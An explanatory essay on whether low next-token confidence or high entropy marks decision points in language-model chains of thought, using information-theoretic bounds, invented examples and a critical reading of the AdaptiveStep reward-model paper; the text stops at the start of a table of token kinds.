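# Does low next-token confidence mark a decision point in a language model's reasoning?

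## What are next-token confidence and a decision point?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the next-token distribution. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Almost all of the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over dozens of names after "My favourite city is".

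Sampling means picking the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding means always taking the most probable one. Temperature, written $T$, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The model first gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

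If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.91 and 0.09 at a temperature of 0.6, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. Any number computed from the distribution therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model.

Reasoning models write out their intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token is drawn at random, so two chains for the same problem can end in different answers. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) drew 16 chains from a small reasoning model for each of 200 competition maths problems. A single chain was right 78.6% of the time, while the most common answer among the 16 was right on 92.0% of the problems. It would be useful to know where between the question and the answer the chains diverge.

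Researchers often assume that a model's possible lines of reasoning diverge where the next-token distribution spreads out. They cut solutions into steps at these places, concentrate training on them, and start alternative attempts from them. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveyed earlier work and found no consensus on whether these tokens mark real decision points or only a model's uncertainty. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, because "confidence" and "decision point" each have several meanings.

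### Four measures of confidence

A model's "confidence" in a token refers to the probabilities it assigns. The simplest measure is the probability of the token that was sampled. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide where one reasoning step ends and the next begins. A related measure is the probability of the most likely token, whether or not that token was sampled. *AdaptiveStep* uses this measure too, at a different stage. When it falls below a threshold during generation, a second model chooses among the leading candidates.

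Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one token is certain and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely, which gives 0.69 for two tokens and 2.30 for ten. High entropy means low confidence. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, not of the word that appears there. The same word can appear where entropy is high in one sentence and where it is almost zero in another.

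The fourth measure averages logarithms over the $k$ most probable tokens, with $p_{(1)}$ the largest probability, $p_{(2)}$ the next, and so on:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_{(j)}$$

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its DeepConf method on this score. A higher score means more confidence because, when one token has nearly all the probability, the other tokens have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, which the minus sign turns into a large score. The lowest possible score is $\ln k$, reached when $k$ tokens share all the probability equally.

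Scores with different values of $k$ are not comparable. Mallappa uses 20, whereas *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses 5 to save storage. The direction of the score also needs checking, because Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, print the formula without the minus sign and then select the position with the lowest score. Read literally, that rule selects the most concentrated distribution, although their stated aim is to find the least confident position.

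The four measures usually move together, but they don't have to. In an invented peaked distribution over five tokens, the top token has probability 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each. In an invented split distribution over the same tokens, two have probability 0.497 each and the other three have 0.002 each.

| Measure | Peaked | Split | Less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sampled token | 0.96, or 0.01 after an unlikely draw | 0.497 on nearly every draw | Depends on the draw |
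| Probability of the top token | 0.96 | 0.497 | Split |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.22 | 0.73 | Split |
| Top-k score, k = 5 | 3.69 | 4.01 | Peaked |

Sampling from the peaked distribution yields one of the 0.01 tokens 4% of the time. Confidence measured from the sampled token is then very low, even though the distribution strongly favours one token. The top-k score has a different problem. It is higher for a near-even split between two tokens than for a distribution with one token at 0.96, because it depends so heavily on how small the probabilities of the lower-ranked tokens are. Top probability and entropy agree in this table, but they can also disagree. When the top token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 if a single other token has the remaining 0.5, and 2.65 if fifty other tokens have 0.01 each.

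Sampling rarely draws an improbable token from a peaked distribution, because nearly all the probability is on other tokens. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 709 tokens at which a solution's chance of success dropped sharply, and in only six cases had the model sampled a lower-ranked token where it was nearly certain of the top one. Still, a method that looks only at the lowest few percent of sampled-token probabilities can pick up these draws, since they rank at the bottom.

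The choice of measure also changes results for whole chains. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compared several measures as indicators of reasoning quality and reported average correlations of 0.571 for negative entropy, 0.527 for mean log-probability of the sampled tokens, and 0.219 for negative perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, so the last two figures come from the same quantity on different scales. *Functional Entropy* (2026) lists other measures, including the gap between the two most probable tokens, so a claim about "low confidence" is vague unless it specifies the measure.

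### Three meanings of "decision point"

In one usage, a decision point is a boundary between steps. To train a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution as well as its final answer, developers first have to split example solutions into steps and label each step. They commonly split them at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens. Liu and colleagues object that such rules miss the true decision points in a text, and they split at low-confidence tokens instead.

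A second usage defines a decision point by its role, as a place where a reader would see a plan or method being chosen, or a change of direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned this definition into a procedure in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. They collected phrases of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Tokens inside phrases such as "let's try a different approach" count as planning tokens. All others count as execution tokens, whether they belong to arithmetic, formatting or routine wording. They describe their list as precise but not exhaustive, so tokens in some real changes of plan will be counted as execution tokens.

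In the third usage, a position is a decision point by outcome if different next tokens lead to different distributions of final answers. A line break or planning phrase doesn't have to affect the answer, so it may not be a decision point in this sense. We test whether a position qualifies with rollouts, which are continuations that the model samples from a given point through to an answer. If 48 of 64 rollouts from some point reach the correct answer, the estimated chance of success there is 0.75.

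In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to alternatives at a single position. They take a finished response, replace one token with a probable alternative, and sample many continuations from there. If the resulting distribution of answers differs from the original one by more than a set threshold, the token forks the text. In their example, a question about the British head of state, the answer is Queen Elizabeth if the chain contains "The current year is 2021" and King Charles if the year given is 2024.

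The three meanings can fall on three different tokens even in a very short solution. Suppose Ana invites four friends to dinner and everyone at the table eats 3 dumplings. How many dumplings do they eat? A model might write:

> There are 5 people at the table.
>
> Multiplying, 5 × 3 = 15.

The step boundary is the line break after the first sentence. The choice of method comes at "Multiplying", where the text could have had "Adding" and continued with 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3, which is also 15. The answer depends on the first "5", because a "4" there would leave Ana out and lead to 12.

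If "Multiplying" and "Adding" each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and the answer is the same either way. If "5" has probability 0.97 and "4" has 0.03, the entropy is only 0.13 nats, but this choice determines whether the answer is 15 or 12. The model may also split its probability between "at the table" and "in total", which affects neither the plan nor the answer. Entropy combines the uncertainty from different kinds of choice at a token into one number. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) point out that one next-token distribution mixes choices such as whether to write a connecting word like "Wait", which connecting word to write, and what the substantive continuation should be.

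An error like the dumpling one has occurred in practice. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a small Llama model solving a school word problem about a birthday. After "There are 4 friends", the model's top choice was a comma, and the solution that followed did not count the host. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for frequent tokens, "invited" replaced the comma as the top choice and the solution was correct. They present the case as an illustration, not a causal analysis, but it does show that an answer can depend on a punctuation mark that a reader looking for plans would skip.

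Studies that measure outcomes also differ in how they define a decision point. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft model, defines a pivotal token as one that sharply raises or lowers the probability of success. Ko and colleagues look only for drops, comparing the chance of success just before and just after the token that the model wrote. In the dumpling solution, writing "5" raises that chance from 0.97 to 1, while writing "4" at the same position lowers it from 0.97 to 0, so only the solution with "4" contains what they call a cliff token. Bigelow's method tests alternative tokens, so it could find the fork in either solution, provided that its cutoff for testing includes tokens with a probability of 3%.

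The phrase "forking token" is used in both senses. Wang, Yu and colleagues use it for tokens with high entropy, while Bigelow and colleagues use it for a token whose replacement changes the outcome. Al-Khalili and colleagues treat pivot, forking and critical tokens as names for the same thing. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) define decision points as positions whose entropy exceeds a threshold. Low confidence then marks a decision point by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The question can be tested only if decision points are identified by something other than confidence.

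### What reliable marking demands

Confidence is attractive as a marker mainly because the model already computes the next-token distribution. Measuring outcomes requires rollouts, which take a lot of extra computation. Ko and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per position for 1,610 solutions, with some early stopping, which took 4,047 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

Using low confidence to find decision points is most appealing in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of attempts, the program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the update makes tokens from successful attempts more probable and tokens from failed ones less probable. Usually every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it settled the answer or just completed a word, so a way to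 find the tokens that mattered with little computation would be very useful.

A marker's precision is the share of flagged tokens that are decision points, and its recall is the share of decision points that it flags. The two can differ. To save computation, Ko and colleagues tried testing the chance of success only at the ends of four-token chunks. Of the flagged chunks, 60.2% contained a cliff token, but the flags covered only 40.7% of all cliff tokens, partly because a drop followed by a quick recovery within a chunk doesn't show up at its ends.

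Mallappa found that the top-k score falls sharply at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", on average to 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's mean on one set of problems and 1.0 on another. So words that announce a change of direction tend to have low confidence. This is evidence about recall, not about precision, which is the share of low-confidence tokens that are such words. Precision is limited by the base rate, meaning the share of all tokens that are decision points. In Mallappa's chains, these words make up roughly 7 tokens in 1,000. A marker that flags the least confident fifth of all tokens flags 200 in 1,000, so even if it caught all 7, its precision for these words would be 3.5%. There are other ways to change direction, so the maximum precision for decision points by role in general is higher, but the base rate still limits it.

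Cliff tokens are even rarer. Ko and colleagues found 709 in their 1,610 solutions, fewer than one for every two solutions. The count also depends on the threshold. Their rule requires a drop of more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise, and raising the 0.1 to 0.4 leaves only 80.

A precision of 3.5% is low, but it is five times the base rate, which is the precision that random flagging would achieve. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A training method may tolerate many false flags if it misses few decision points. Someone who reads a single dip in confidence as the moment a model chose its approach would be wrong about 96 times out of 100.

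This is why a fair test includes a comparison with random positions. Papamichalis and Ruane shortened chains of thought by keeping only the tokens that scored highest on one of several measures, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. Some of the apparent success came from chains that restated the answer. After they removed those restatements, no token-scoring rule did better than keeping a random unbroken block of text.

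A random control has to randomize the property being tested. Akgül and colleagues took the positions where a model after reinforcement learning preferred a different token from the original model. Swapping in the trained model's choices at those positions reproduced its accuracy, while swapping in random plausible tokens did not help. This control changed the tokens but kept the same positions, so it doesn't test whether the positions themselves are special. To show that they are, an experimenter would have to make comparable swaps elsewhere in the text and find that they matter less.

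## Does uncertainty about the next token imply uncertainty about the outcome?

The argument for reading low confidence as a fork in the reasoning is that several next tokens are plausible, and each begins a different continuation. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, by Wang and colleagues, describes high-entropy tokens as forks that steer a model toward different reasoning paths. *ARES* (2025), which proposes a way to adapt a model's reasoning to the problem's difficulty, predicts that information about the answer will concentrate in stretches of high entropy.

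High entropy means, by definition, that the probability is spread over several possible next tokens. Choosing a different token gives a different continuation, but only in the weak sense that two texts with one different word are different texts. The reasoning is at a fork only if the continuations lead to different outcomes, and the next-token distribution can't show whether they do because it covers only one token. For example, a model may be unsure whether to begin a solution with "So, 5 × 3" or "Thus, 5 × 3", but the calculation is the same in both. Bigelow and colleagues, who set out to find forks, expected that most of the tokens a model is likely to sample would change only surface features of the text.

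So the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A weaker statement does follow, and it concerns high confidence rather than low.

### How much one token can decide

Fix the text up to some position. Let $X$ be the token that the model samples next, and let $A$ be the final answer it reaches after continuing from there. Mutual information measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$:

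$$I(X;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid X)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the entropy of the answer before the model picks the token, and $H(A \mid X)$ is its average entropy afterwards. The mutual information is 0 if the distribution of answers is the same after every possible token. If it is above 0, the position is a decision point by outcome.

Both $H(A) - H(A \mid X)$ and $H(X) - H(X \mid A)$ equal $H(X) + H(A) - H(X,A)$, where $H(X,A)$ is the entropy of the pair. Mutual information therefore works in both directions:

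$$I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X \mid A) \le H(X)$$

A token can't carry more information about the answer than its own entropy, because $H(X \mid A)$, the uncertainty about the token that remains when someone knows only the answer, can't be negative.

The dumpling problem shows both extremes. The answer determines whether the model wrote "5" or "4" people, so $H(X \mid A)$ is 0 and all 0.13 nats of entropy at that position are information about the answer. The choice between "Multiplying" and "Adding" is independent of the answer, so the 0.69 nats of entropy there include no information about it.

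This way of measuring a choice comes from reinforcement learning. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) used the mutual information between an agent's action and its later reward to explain why some tasks are hard to learn. In one example, an agent moves around a large grid and gets a reward only at a distant goal. It chooses among four directions with equal probability, so each choice has the highest possible entropy, $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. But it almost never reaches the goal whichever way it steps, so its actions carry almost no information about the reward.

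He, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*. They proved that the information a token carries about the reward at the end of the attempt is at most the token's entropy. They call high entropy necessary but not sufficient for a token to carry much of this information. The information equals the entropy only if the outcome and the preceding text together reveal exactly which token the model wrote.

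Mutual information can't exceed $H(A)$ either, and this limit is often the lower of the two. If $A$ records only whether the answer is right or wrong, $H(A)$ is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. At a position with an entropy of 3 nats, at least 2.3 nats must therefore concern something other than correctness. The limit also drops as a solution proceeds. In one of Bigelow and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to identify an actress by her date of birth and a film. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrongly named "Mia" as the actress with that birthday. From then on, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. A later token in that response could have very high entropy and still have almost no effect on the answer, because the answer was already nearly certain.

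### A bound from the top probability

A similar guarantee holds for the probability of the top token. Call that probability $p$. Before the model picks a token, its distribution of answers $P$ is a mixture:

$$P = p\,P_{\text{top}} + (1-p)\,P_{\text{other}}$$

$P_{\text{top}}$ is the distribution of answers after the top token, and $P_{\text{other}}$ is the distribution after the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting $P$ from $P_{\text{top}}$ gives

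$$P_{\text{top}} - P = (1-p)\,(P_{\text{top}} - P_{\text{other}})$$

Total variation distance, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, such as "the answer is correct". It can't exceed 1, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{top}}, P) = (1-p)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{top}}, P_{\text{other}}) \le 1-p$$

If the top token has a probability of $p = 0.97$, writing it can't raise or lower the chance of a correct answer by more than $1 - p = 0.03$. The same limit applies to any other token, with that token's probability as $p$.

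This puts a firm limit on where cliff tokens can occur. A token with a probability of 0.9 or higher can't cause the drop of more than 0.1 that Ko and colleagues require, so any cliff found there must be an error of estimation. (This assumes that the rollouts and the probabilities use the same temperature.)

When confidence is low, the bound allows a wide range of effects. If the top token has probability 0.5, committing to it may shift the distribution of answers by as much as 0.5 or not at all.

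### Four invented positions

Suppose a model solving maths problems reaches each of the following positions. The outcome $A$ is whether the final answer is right or wrong.

At the *openers* position, the model is starting a sentence and gives "So", "Thus", "Now", "Then" and "Next" a 20% probability each. The rest of the solution is the same whichever word it picks. At the *names* position, it is naming a shopkeeper in a made-up example and chooses among fifty equally likely names, none of which affects the arithmetic. At the *methods* position, it chooses between two equally likely approaches. One leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the other 30%. At the *slip* position, it is copying a number from an earlier line. It has a 95% chance of copying the number correctly, after which it has a 90% chance of reaching a correct answer. If it miscopies the number, the answer is always wrong.

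| Position | Entropy of the token (nats) | Chance of a correct answer | Information about correctness (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3.91 | The same after every name | 0 |
| Openers | 1.61 | The same after every opener | 0 |
| Methods | 0.69 | 90% or 30% | 0.21 |
| Slip | 0.20 | 90% or 0% | 0.11 |

The entropies of the names and openers are $\ln 50$ and $\ln 5$. For the methods, the overall chance of success is 60%, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.673 nats. It is 0.325 after the better method and 0.611 after the worse one, which average 0.468. Choosing a method therefore reduces the entropy of the outcome by an average of 0.673 − 0.468 = 0.205 nats. At the slip position, the overall chance of success is 85.5%, which gives an entropy of 0.414. The entropy is 0.325 after a correct copy and 0 after a miscopy, because failure is then certain. The weighted average is 0.309, so the average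 reduction is 0.105 nats.

The two positions with the highest entropy have no effect on the outcome. The slip has the lowest entropy, yet it provides half as much information about the outcome as the choice of method does. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that a similar reversal can occur when entropy from connecting words masks how uncertain a model is about content.

Wang and colleagues set their threshold for a high-entropy token at 0.672 nats, which one token in five exceeded in the chains they sampled. Applied to the four positions, that threshold would flag the names, the openers and, barely, the methods. Only one of these three affects the outcome, so the precision is one third. It would miss the slip, which also affects the outcome, so the recall is one half. Both figures depend on which positions I chose to invent. In general, though, a threshold of $\theta$ catches every position with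 more than $\theta$ nats of information because, by the bound, a position's entropy is at least as large as its information.

At a threshold of 0.672 nats, this guarantee is nearly useless for right-or-wrong outcomes, because a token can carry at most 0.693 nats of information about them. A token can exceed 0.672 only if the chance of success beforehand is roughly between 40% and 60% and the token settles the outcome almost completely. The choice of method carries only 0.21 nats. Its entropy is above the threshold, but if the model had favoured one method by 70 to 30, the entropy would have been 0.61 and the threshold would have missed the choice.

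The zeros in the table are idealisations, because a real model may continue slightly differently after "Then" than after "So". If one of the five openers led to a correct answer 91% of the time and the other four 90%, the information would be only about 0.0001 nats. But a change in wording that looks trivial to a reader can greatly affect a model's answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 100% to approximately 0. That test edited the question instead of comparing the model's own next tokens, so it doesn't measure the information at an opener, but it shows why researchers have to test whether words are interchangeable instead of inferring it from their meaning.

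Whether a study finds a decision point also depends on which outcome it measures. Suppose one method always gives 17, the other always gives 23, and the correct answer is 20. The choice of method determines the answer, but the answer is wrong either way. A study would therefore detect this decision point only if it recorded the answers themselves, not just whether they were correct.

### When a ceiling becomes a score

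Entropy is easy to compute and mutual information isn't, so entropy is sometimes used in its place. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this for whole reasoning steps, to shorten chains of thought by removing some of them. It adds up the entropies of the tokens in a step and proves that the sum is an upper limit on the information that the step carries about the answer. It then describes the sum as a measure of the step's contribution. The proof shows that a step with low total entropy contributes little, but a step with high total entropy may contribute nothing if it is just long and could have been worded in many interchangeable ways.

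Their bound also applies to what a step adds for someone who already has all the other steps, including the later ones, which is different from the information at a fork. In the dumpling solution, "5 × 3 = 15" repeats the number of people from the line before it, "There are 5 people at the table." Given the later line, the earlier one adds nothing, even though the model settled the answer when it wrote the "5" in that earlier line. This quantity may be suitable for deleting redundant steps, but a step can be redundant in the finished text and still be where the outcome was decided.

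In practice, Li and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens because longer steps would otherwise score higher. The average lacks the sum's guarantee. For example, a 100-token step with an average entropy of 0.05 nats has a total of 5 nats, far more than enough to determine whether an answer is right, but it would rank below a two-token step with an average of 0.5 nats and a total of 1 nat.

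Entropy may differ between successful and failed solutions even if the uncertain tokens didn't affect the outcome, because a hard problem may make a model both unsure of its wording and likely to fail. He et al. found that tokens from failed attempts were more common among the high-entropy tokens of their training data, but they warn that this association doesn't estimate the information in a token. Entropy at a position is fixed before the model picks a token there, so it is the same whichever token the model picks.

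### Where the guarantee runs out

High confidence at a position limits how much the sampled token can change the chance of success on average, but the effect can still be very large when the model samples an improbable token. At the slip position, a correct copy raises the chance of success from 85.5% to 90%, a shift of 0.045, which is just inside the limit of 0.05. A miscopy lowers it from 85.5% to 0. The total variation bound for the miscopied token is 0.95, which allows almost any change.

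Arumugam and colleagues also define the information carried by a single action, before averaging, as the divergence between the outcome distributions with and without knowledge of that action. For the miscopied number, this is $\ln(1/0.145)$, or 1.93 nats, nearly ten times the entropy of the position. Weighted by the miscopied number's 5% probability, this value accounts for 92% of the average information at that position. When someone examines a single failed solution, low entropy at a position is therefore no reason to dismiss the token the model wrote there if that token was improbable.

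A chain of thought also has thousands of positions, and small amounts add up. *IAPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason in fewer tokens, measures a token's informativeness by its mutual information with the answer, given the text before it. By the chain rule of information theory, these amounts, averaged over the possible preceding texts, sum to the information that the whole chain carries about the answer:

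$$I(X_1,\dots,X_n;A) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(X_t;A \mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1})$$

Wang and colleagues found that slightly over half of the tokens in their sample had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Suppose that at each of 1,000 tokens in a chain, a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error that leads to a wrong answer. The entropy at each token is 0.008 nats, which puts them all in the more confident half. The chance of at least one error is still $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, so most attempts would fail, and each failure would begin at a token where the model was almost certain.

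Confident tokens contribute little entropy, but this doesn't rule out that they decide whether an answer is right. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost zero to the total. Papamichalis and Ruane measured a mean entropy of 0.45 nats per token when a small reasoning model wrote solutions to competition maths problems. At that rate, a chain of 10,000 tokens has a total of 4,500 nats. If the confident tokens supplied just 0.1% of that, they would have 4.5 nats between them, more than six times the 0.69 nats needed to settle whether the answer is right. This calculation doesn't show that confident tokens actually decide outcomes.

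Bigelow and colleagues give some evidence that the chances of unlikely forks add up in practice. At each position in a response, they looked for alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% that would substantially change the distribution of outcomes. They then estimated the chance that GPT-3.5 would reach the end of the response without sampling any of them. Across seven tasks, the average chance ranged from 13% to 33%. This estimate includes positions where the model was quite unsure as well as positions where it was fairly confident, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of confident tokens. It also excludes alternatives with a probability below 5%.

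Both bounds also assume that the model generates the token itself. An experimenter can insert a token that the model would almost never write, which may drastically change the outcome at any position. Bigelow and colleagues imagine a story that begins "Billy woke up in a" and continues with "coconut". They test only probable alternatives because nearly any position would become a fork if any token were allowed. Forcing a replacement at a confident position can therefore have a large effect without violating the bounds.

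Finally, the bounds concern outcomes, and a decision point by role needn't affect the outcome, as "Multiplying" and "Adding" show. The same proof covers the choice of method if $A$ stands for the finished solution's method instead of its answer. A position with low entropy can then decide little about the method, on average. But the text may announce a plan that was never in doubt. Given a problem that plainly calls for proof by induction, a model might write "induction" with a probability of 99%, at an entropy of about 0.06 nats. That word is a decision point by role because it states the plan, but a search for low confidence would miss it.

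## What did AdaptiveStep claim, and what did it measure?

High entropy alone can't show that a choice matters, so the case for low confidence as a marker of decision points has to come from experiments. AdaptiveStep splits solutions into steps at low-confidence tokens. In a summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues say the method gives "more meaningful and informative decision points", but they never define "decision points".

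Liu and colleagues give indirect reasons for trusting confidence. They cite an analysis of arithmetic word problems that traced many errors to wrong calculations and misused words, especially verbs. They also draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and quote his advice to slow down in a "cognitive minefield" on their conference poster. Low-probability tokens are supposed to be the model's equivalent. That is a reasonable hunch, but people hesitate over wording as well as plans, and a model's confidence might also drop for either reason.

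### How AdaptiveStep cuts and labels a solution

AdaptiveStep produces training data for a process reward model. For the maths version, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, a small open model, on maths problems. They then sampled 30 solutions from it for each training problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. They set a probability threshold that 2% of all the sampled tokens fell below, and cut the solutions at those tokens.

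The model wrote eight rollouts from each cut. A step was labeled 1 if at least one rollout reached the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The reward model then learned to predict these labels from the text up to the cut. According to an appendix, the 388,000 solutions contained 78 million tokens, of which 1.517 million were low-confidence, or about four cuts per 200-token solution.

Liu and colleagues take the 2% from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which they cite for the finding that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking, and not from a measurement of how often a model decides something. They report no trials with other values. Even if the figure is right for people, it's hard to see why it should apply to tokens. Because the threshold is set by percentage, the least confident 2% of tokens would still fall below it and produce cuts even if the model became surer of every token.

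The description of the cut is also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues first suggest that a low-confidence token may start a new step, but a few lines later they make it the last token of the previous step. The position of the cut determines what the rollouts measure. If the cut comes before the token, the rollouts resample it and measure the chance of success before the choice, whereas if the cut comes after, they measure the chance of success given the token the model picked. Measuring how the choice changed the chance of success requires both numbers, and AdaptiveStep collects only one.

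The labels would hide most decisions anyway, because they record only whether at least one of eight rollouts succeeded. Suppose a model chooses between a method that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time. After the worse method, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%, so both methods nearly always get the label 1. Even a solution with a 5% chance of success gets a 1 about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues ran more than ten million rollouts from low-confidence positions, enough to study how the chance of success changes around them, but the labels omit how many of each eight succeeded.

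AdaptiveStep's measure can flag slips that entropy would miss. The threshold in the paper's worked examples is 55.7, presumably a percentage. Only the most probable token can have a probability above 50%, so every draw of a lower-ranked token falls below this threshold. If a model gives the right number a probability of 95% but miscopies it by drawing a token with a probability of 5%, AdaptiveStep would cut there, although the entropy is low. This advantage disappears when Liu and colleagues use the reward model to guide new solutions, because they then compare the threshold with the probability of the top token, which in this example is 95% and triggers no check.

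### A worked example with a wrong turn in it

Liu and colleagues print parts of one solution with its confidence scores to show how AdaptiveStep differs from cutting at line breaks. In the problem, Janet pays $40 an hour for 3 hours of clarinet lessons a week and $28 an hour for 5 hours of piano lessons, and the task is to find how much more she spends on piano than on clarinet in a year. The solution calculates $140 a week for piano, adds the $120 for clarinet to get $260, and ends with an answer of 13,520.

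That answer is wrong, although Liu and colleagues don't mention it. The difference in cost between the lessons is $20 a week, or $1,040 over 52 weeks. The solution added the two weekly costs instead of subtracting one from the other, which gave $260 a week and $13,520 over the year.

In the printed parts of Liu and colleagues' illustration of "key decision points", three tokens fall below the threshold and are marked as cuts: the "5" in 28 × 5, with a score of 40.6; the word "music" in "260 on music lessons", with 47.9; and the final answer, with 39.2. The plus sign between 120 and 140, the operation that led to the wrong answer, isn't one of them. The wrong total already appears before "music", and leaving that word out wouldn't have changed the sum. Liu and colleagues omit some lines, so the solution may have gone wrong earlier, at a token they don't show.

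### Better answers, and where they came from

Liu and colleagues tested the reward models in two ways. One was best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one. A solution's score is its lowest score at any cut, so one bad step can be enough to reject it. They trained one reward model from each of the language models Llama and Mistral, and compared them with two released reward models, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM. The Llama-based model did best in three of four tests. The exception was on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and Liu and colleagues point out that both released models had been trained on additional problems from the same source.

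The other test was guided decoding, which is greedy decoding except that the reward model picks the token wherever confidence is below the threshold. In a toy example, a model computes 3 × (1 + 1). Its confidence is below the threshold when it gives the result of 1 + 1, and again later when it gives the number to multiply by 3, so the reward model picks both tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

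| Problems and model writing the solutions | No guidance | Math-Shepherd | ER-PRM | AdaptiveStep (Llama) | AdaptiveStep (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral | 77.10 | 75.66 | 75.13 | 79.53 | 77.33 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.80 | 81.73 | 81.58 | 83.47 | 82.56 |
| MATH500, Mistral | 25.00 | 27.60 | 27.80 | 28.60 | 26.80 |
| MATH500, Llama | 38.80 | 41.00 | 38.60 | 42.00 | 41.20 |

The headline improvements of 3.15% on GSM8K and 14.4% on MATH500 are relative. In percentage points, they are 2.43 and 3.60, and the MATH500 gain amounts to 18 problems out of 500. A separate reward model for code raised the score on 175 programming problems from 26.28% to 28.00%, or three more problems solved. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the score rose from 19.21% to 19.92%.

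These results support a modest version of the claim. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so when guidance changes an answer, the change must start with a token that the reward model replaced at a low-confidence position. Some low-confidence positions are therefore decision points, in the sense that a different token there can change the answer. Replacements by the two rival reward models lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which suggests that a replacement can also spoil a solution. But the experiment didn't measure what share of the replacements mattered. Liu and colleagues also didn't test replacements at random positions, so the results don't show that low-confidence positions matter more than others.

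AdaptiveStep's lead over its rivals is also hard to attribute to the cuts, because the reward models differ in their training problems, in the models that wrote the solutions and rollouts, and in some cases in their base model. Such differences have large effects. On MATH500 solutions written by Mistral, AdaptiveStep's Llama-based reward model beat ER-PRM by 0.8 points, but its Mistral-based one lost to ER-PRM by 1.0, although both were trained on the same cuts. Adding code problems to the Mistral-based model's training data raised its score from 26.80 to 29.00 without changing the cutting rule.

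Liu and colleagues also say their maths training data cost less than 70% as much to build as their rivals' data. Their dataset statistics imply roughly 15 million rollouts for AdaptiveStep (388,000 solutions, 4.90 steps each on average, eight rollouts per step) and 23 million for ER-PRM (273,000 solutions, 5.17 steps, 16 rollouts). AdaptiveStep has more steps to label, 1.9 million against 1.4 million, so the saving comes only from using half as many rollouts per step, not from where it cuts. For code, AdaptiveStep divides each answer into 5.69 steps on average, compared with 14.4 if it cut at every line, but any rule that made as few cuts would save as much.

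### What kinds of tokens fall below the threshold?

Liu and colleagues then count which kinds of tokens have low confidence. "For brevity", they call every low-confidence token a "decision token", so their statistics on uncertain tokens read like statistics on decisions, although they did not test whether these tokens mark decision points.

The counts are still informative if we compare each kind's share of the low-confidence tokens with its share of all tokens. Enrichment is the first share divided by the second. A value of 1 means the kind is as common among low-confidence tokens as among all tokens, and a value of 2 means it is twice as common. The first three columns of numbers are for the Mistral solutions, and the last is for a second set that a Llama model wrote.

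| Kind of token | Share of all tokens (%) | Share of low-confidence tokens (%) | Enrichment | Enrichment (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
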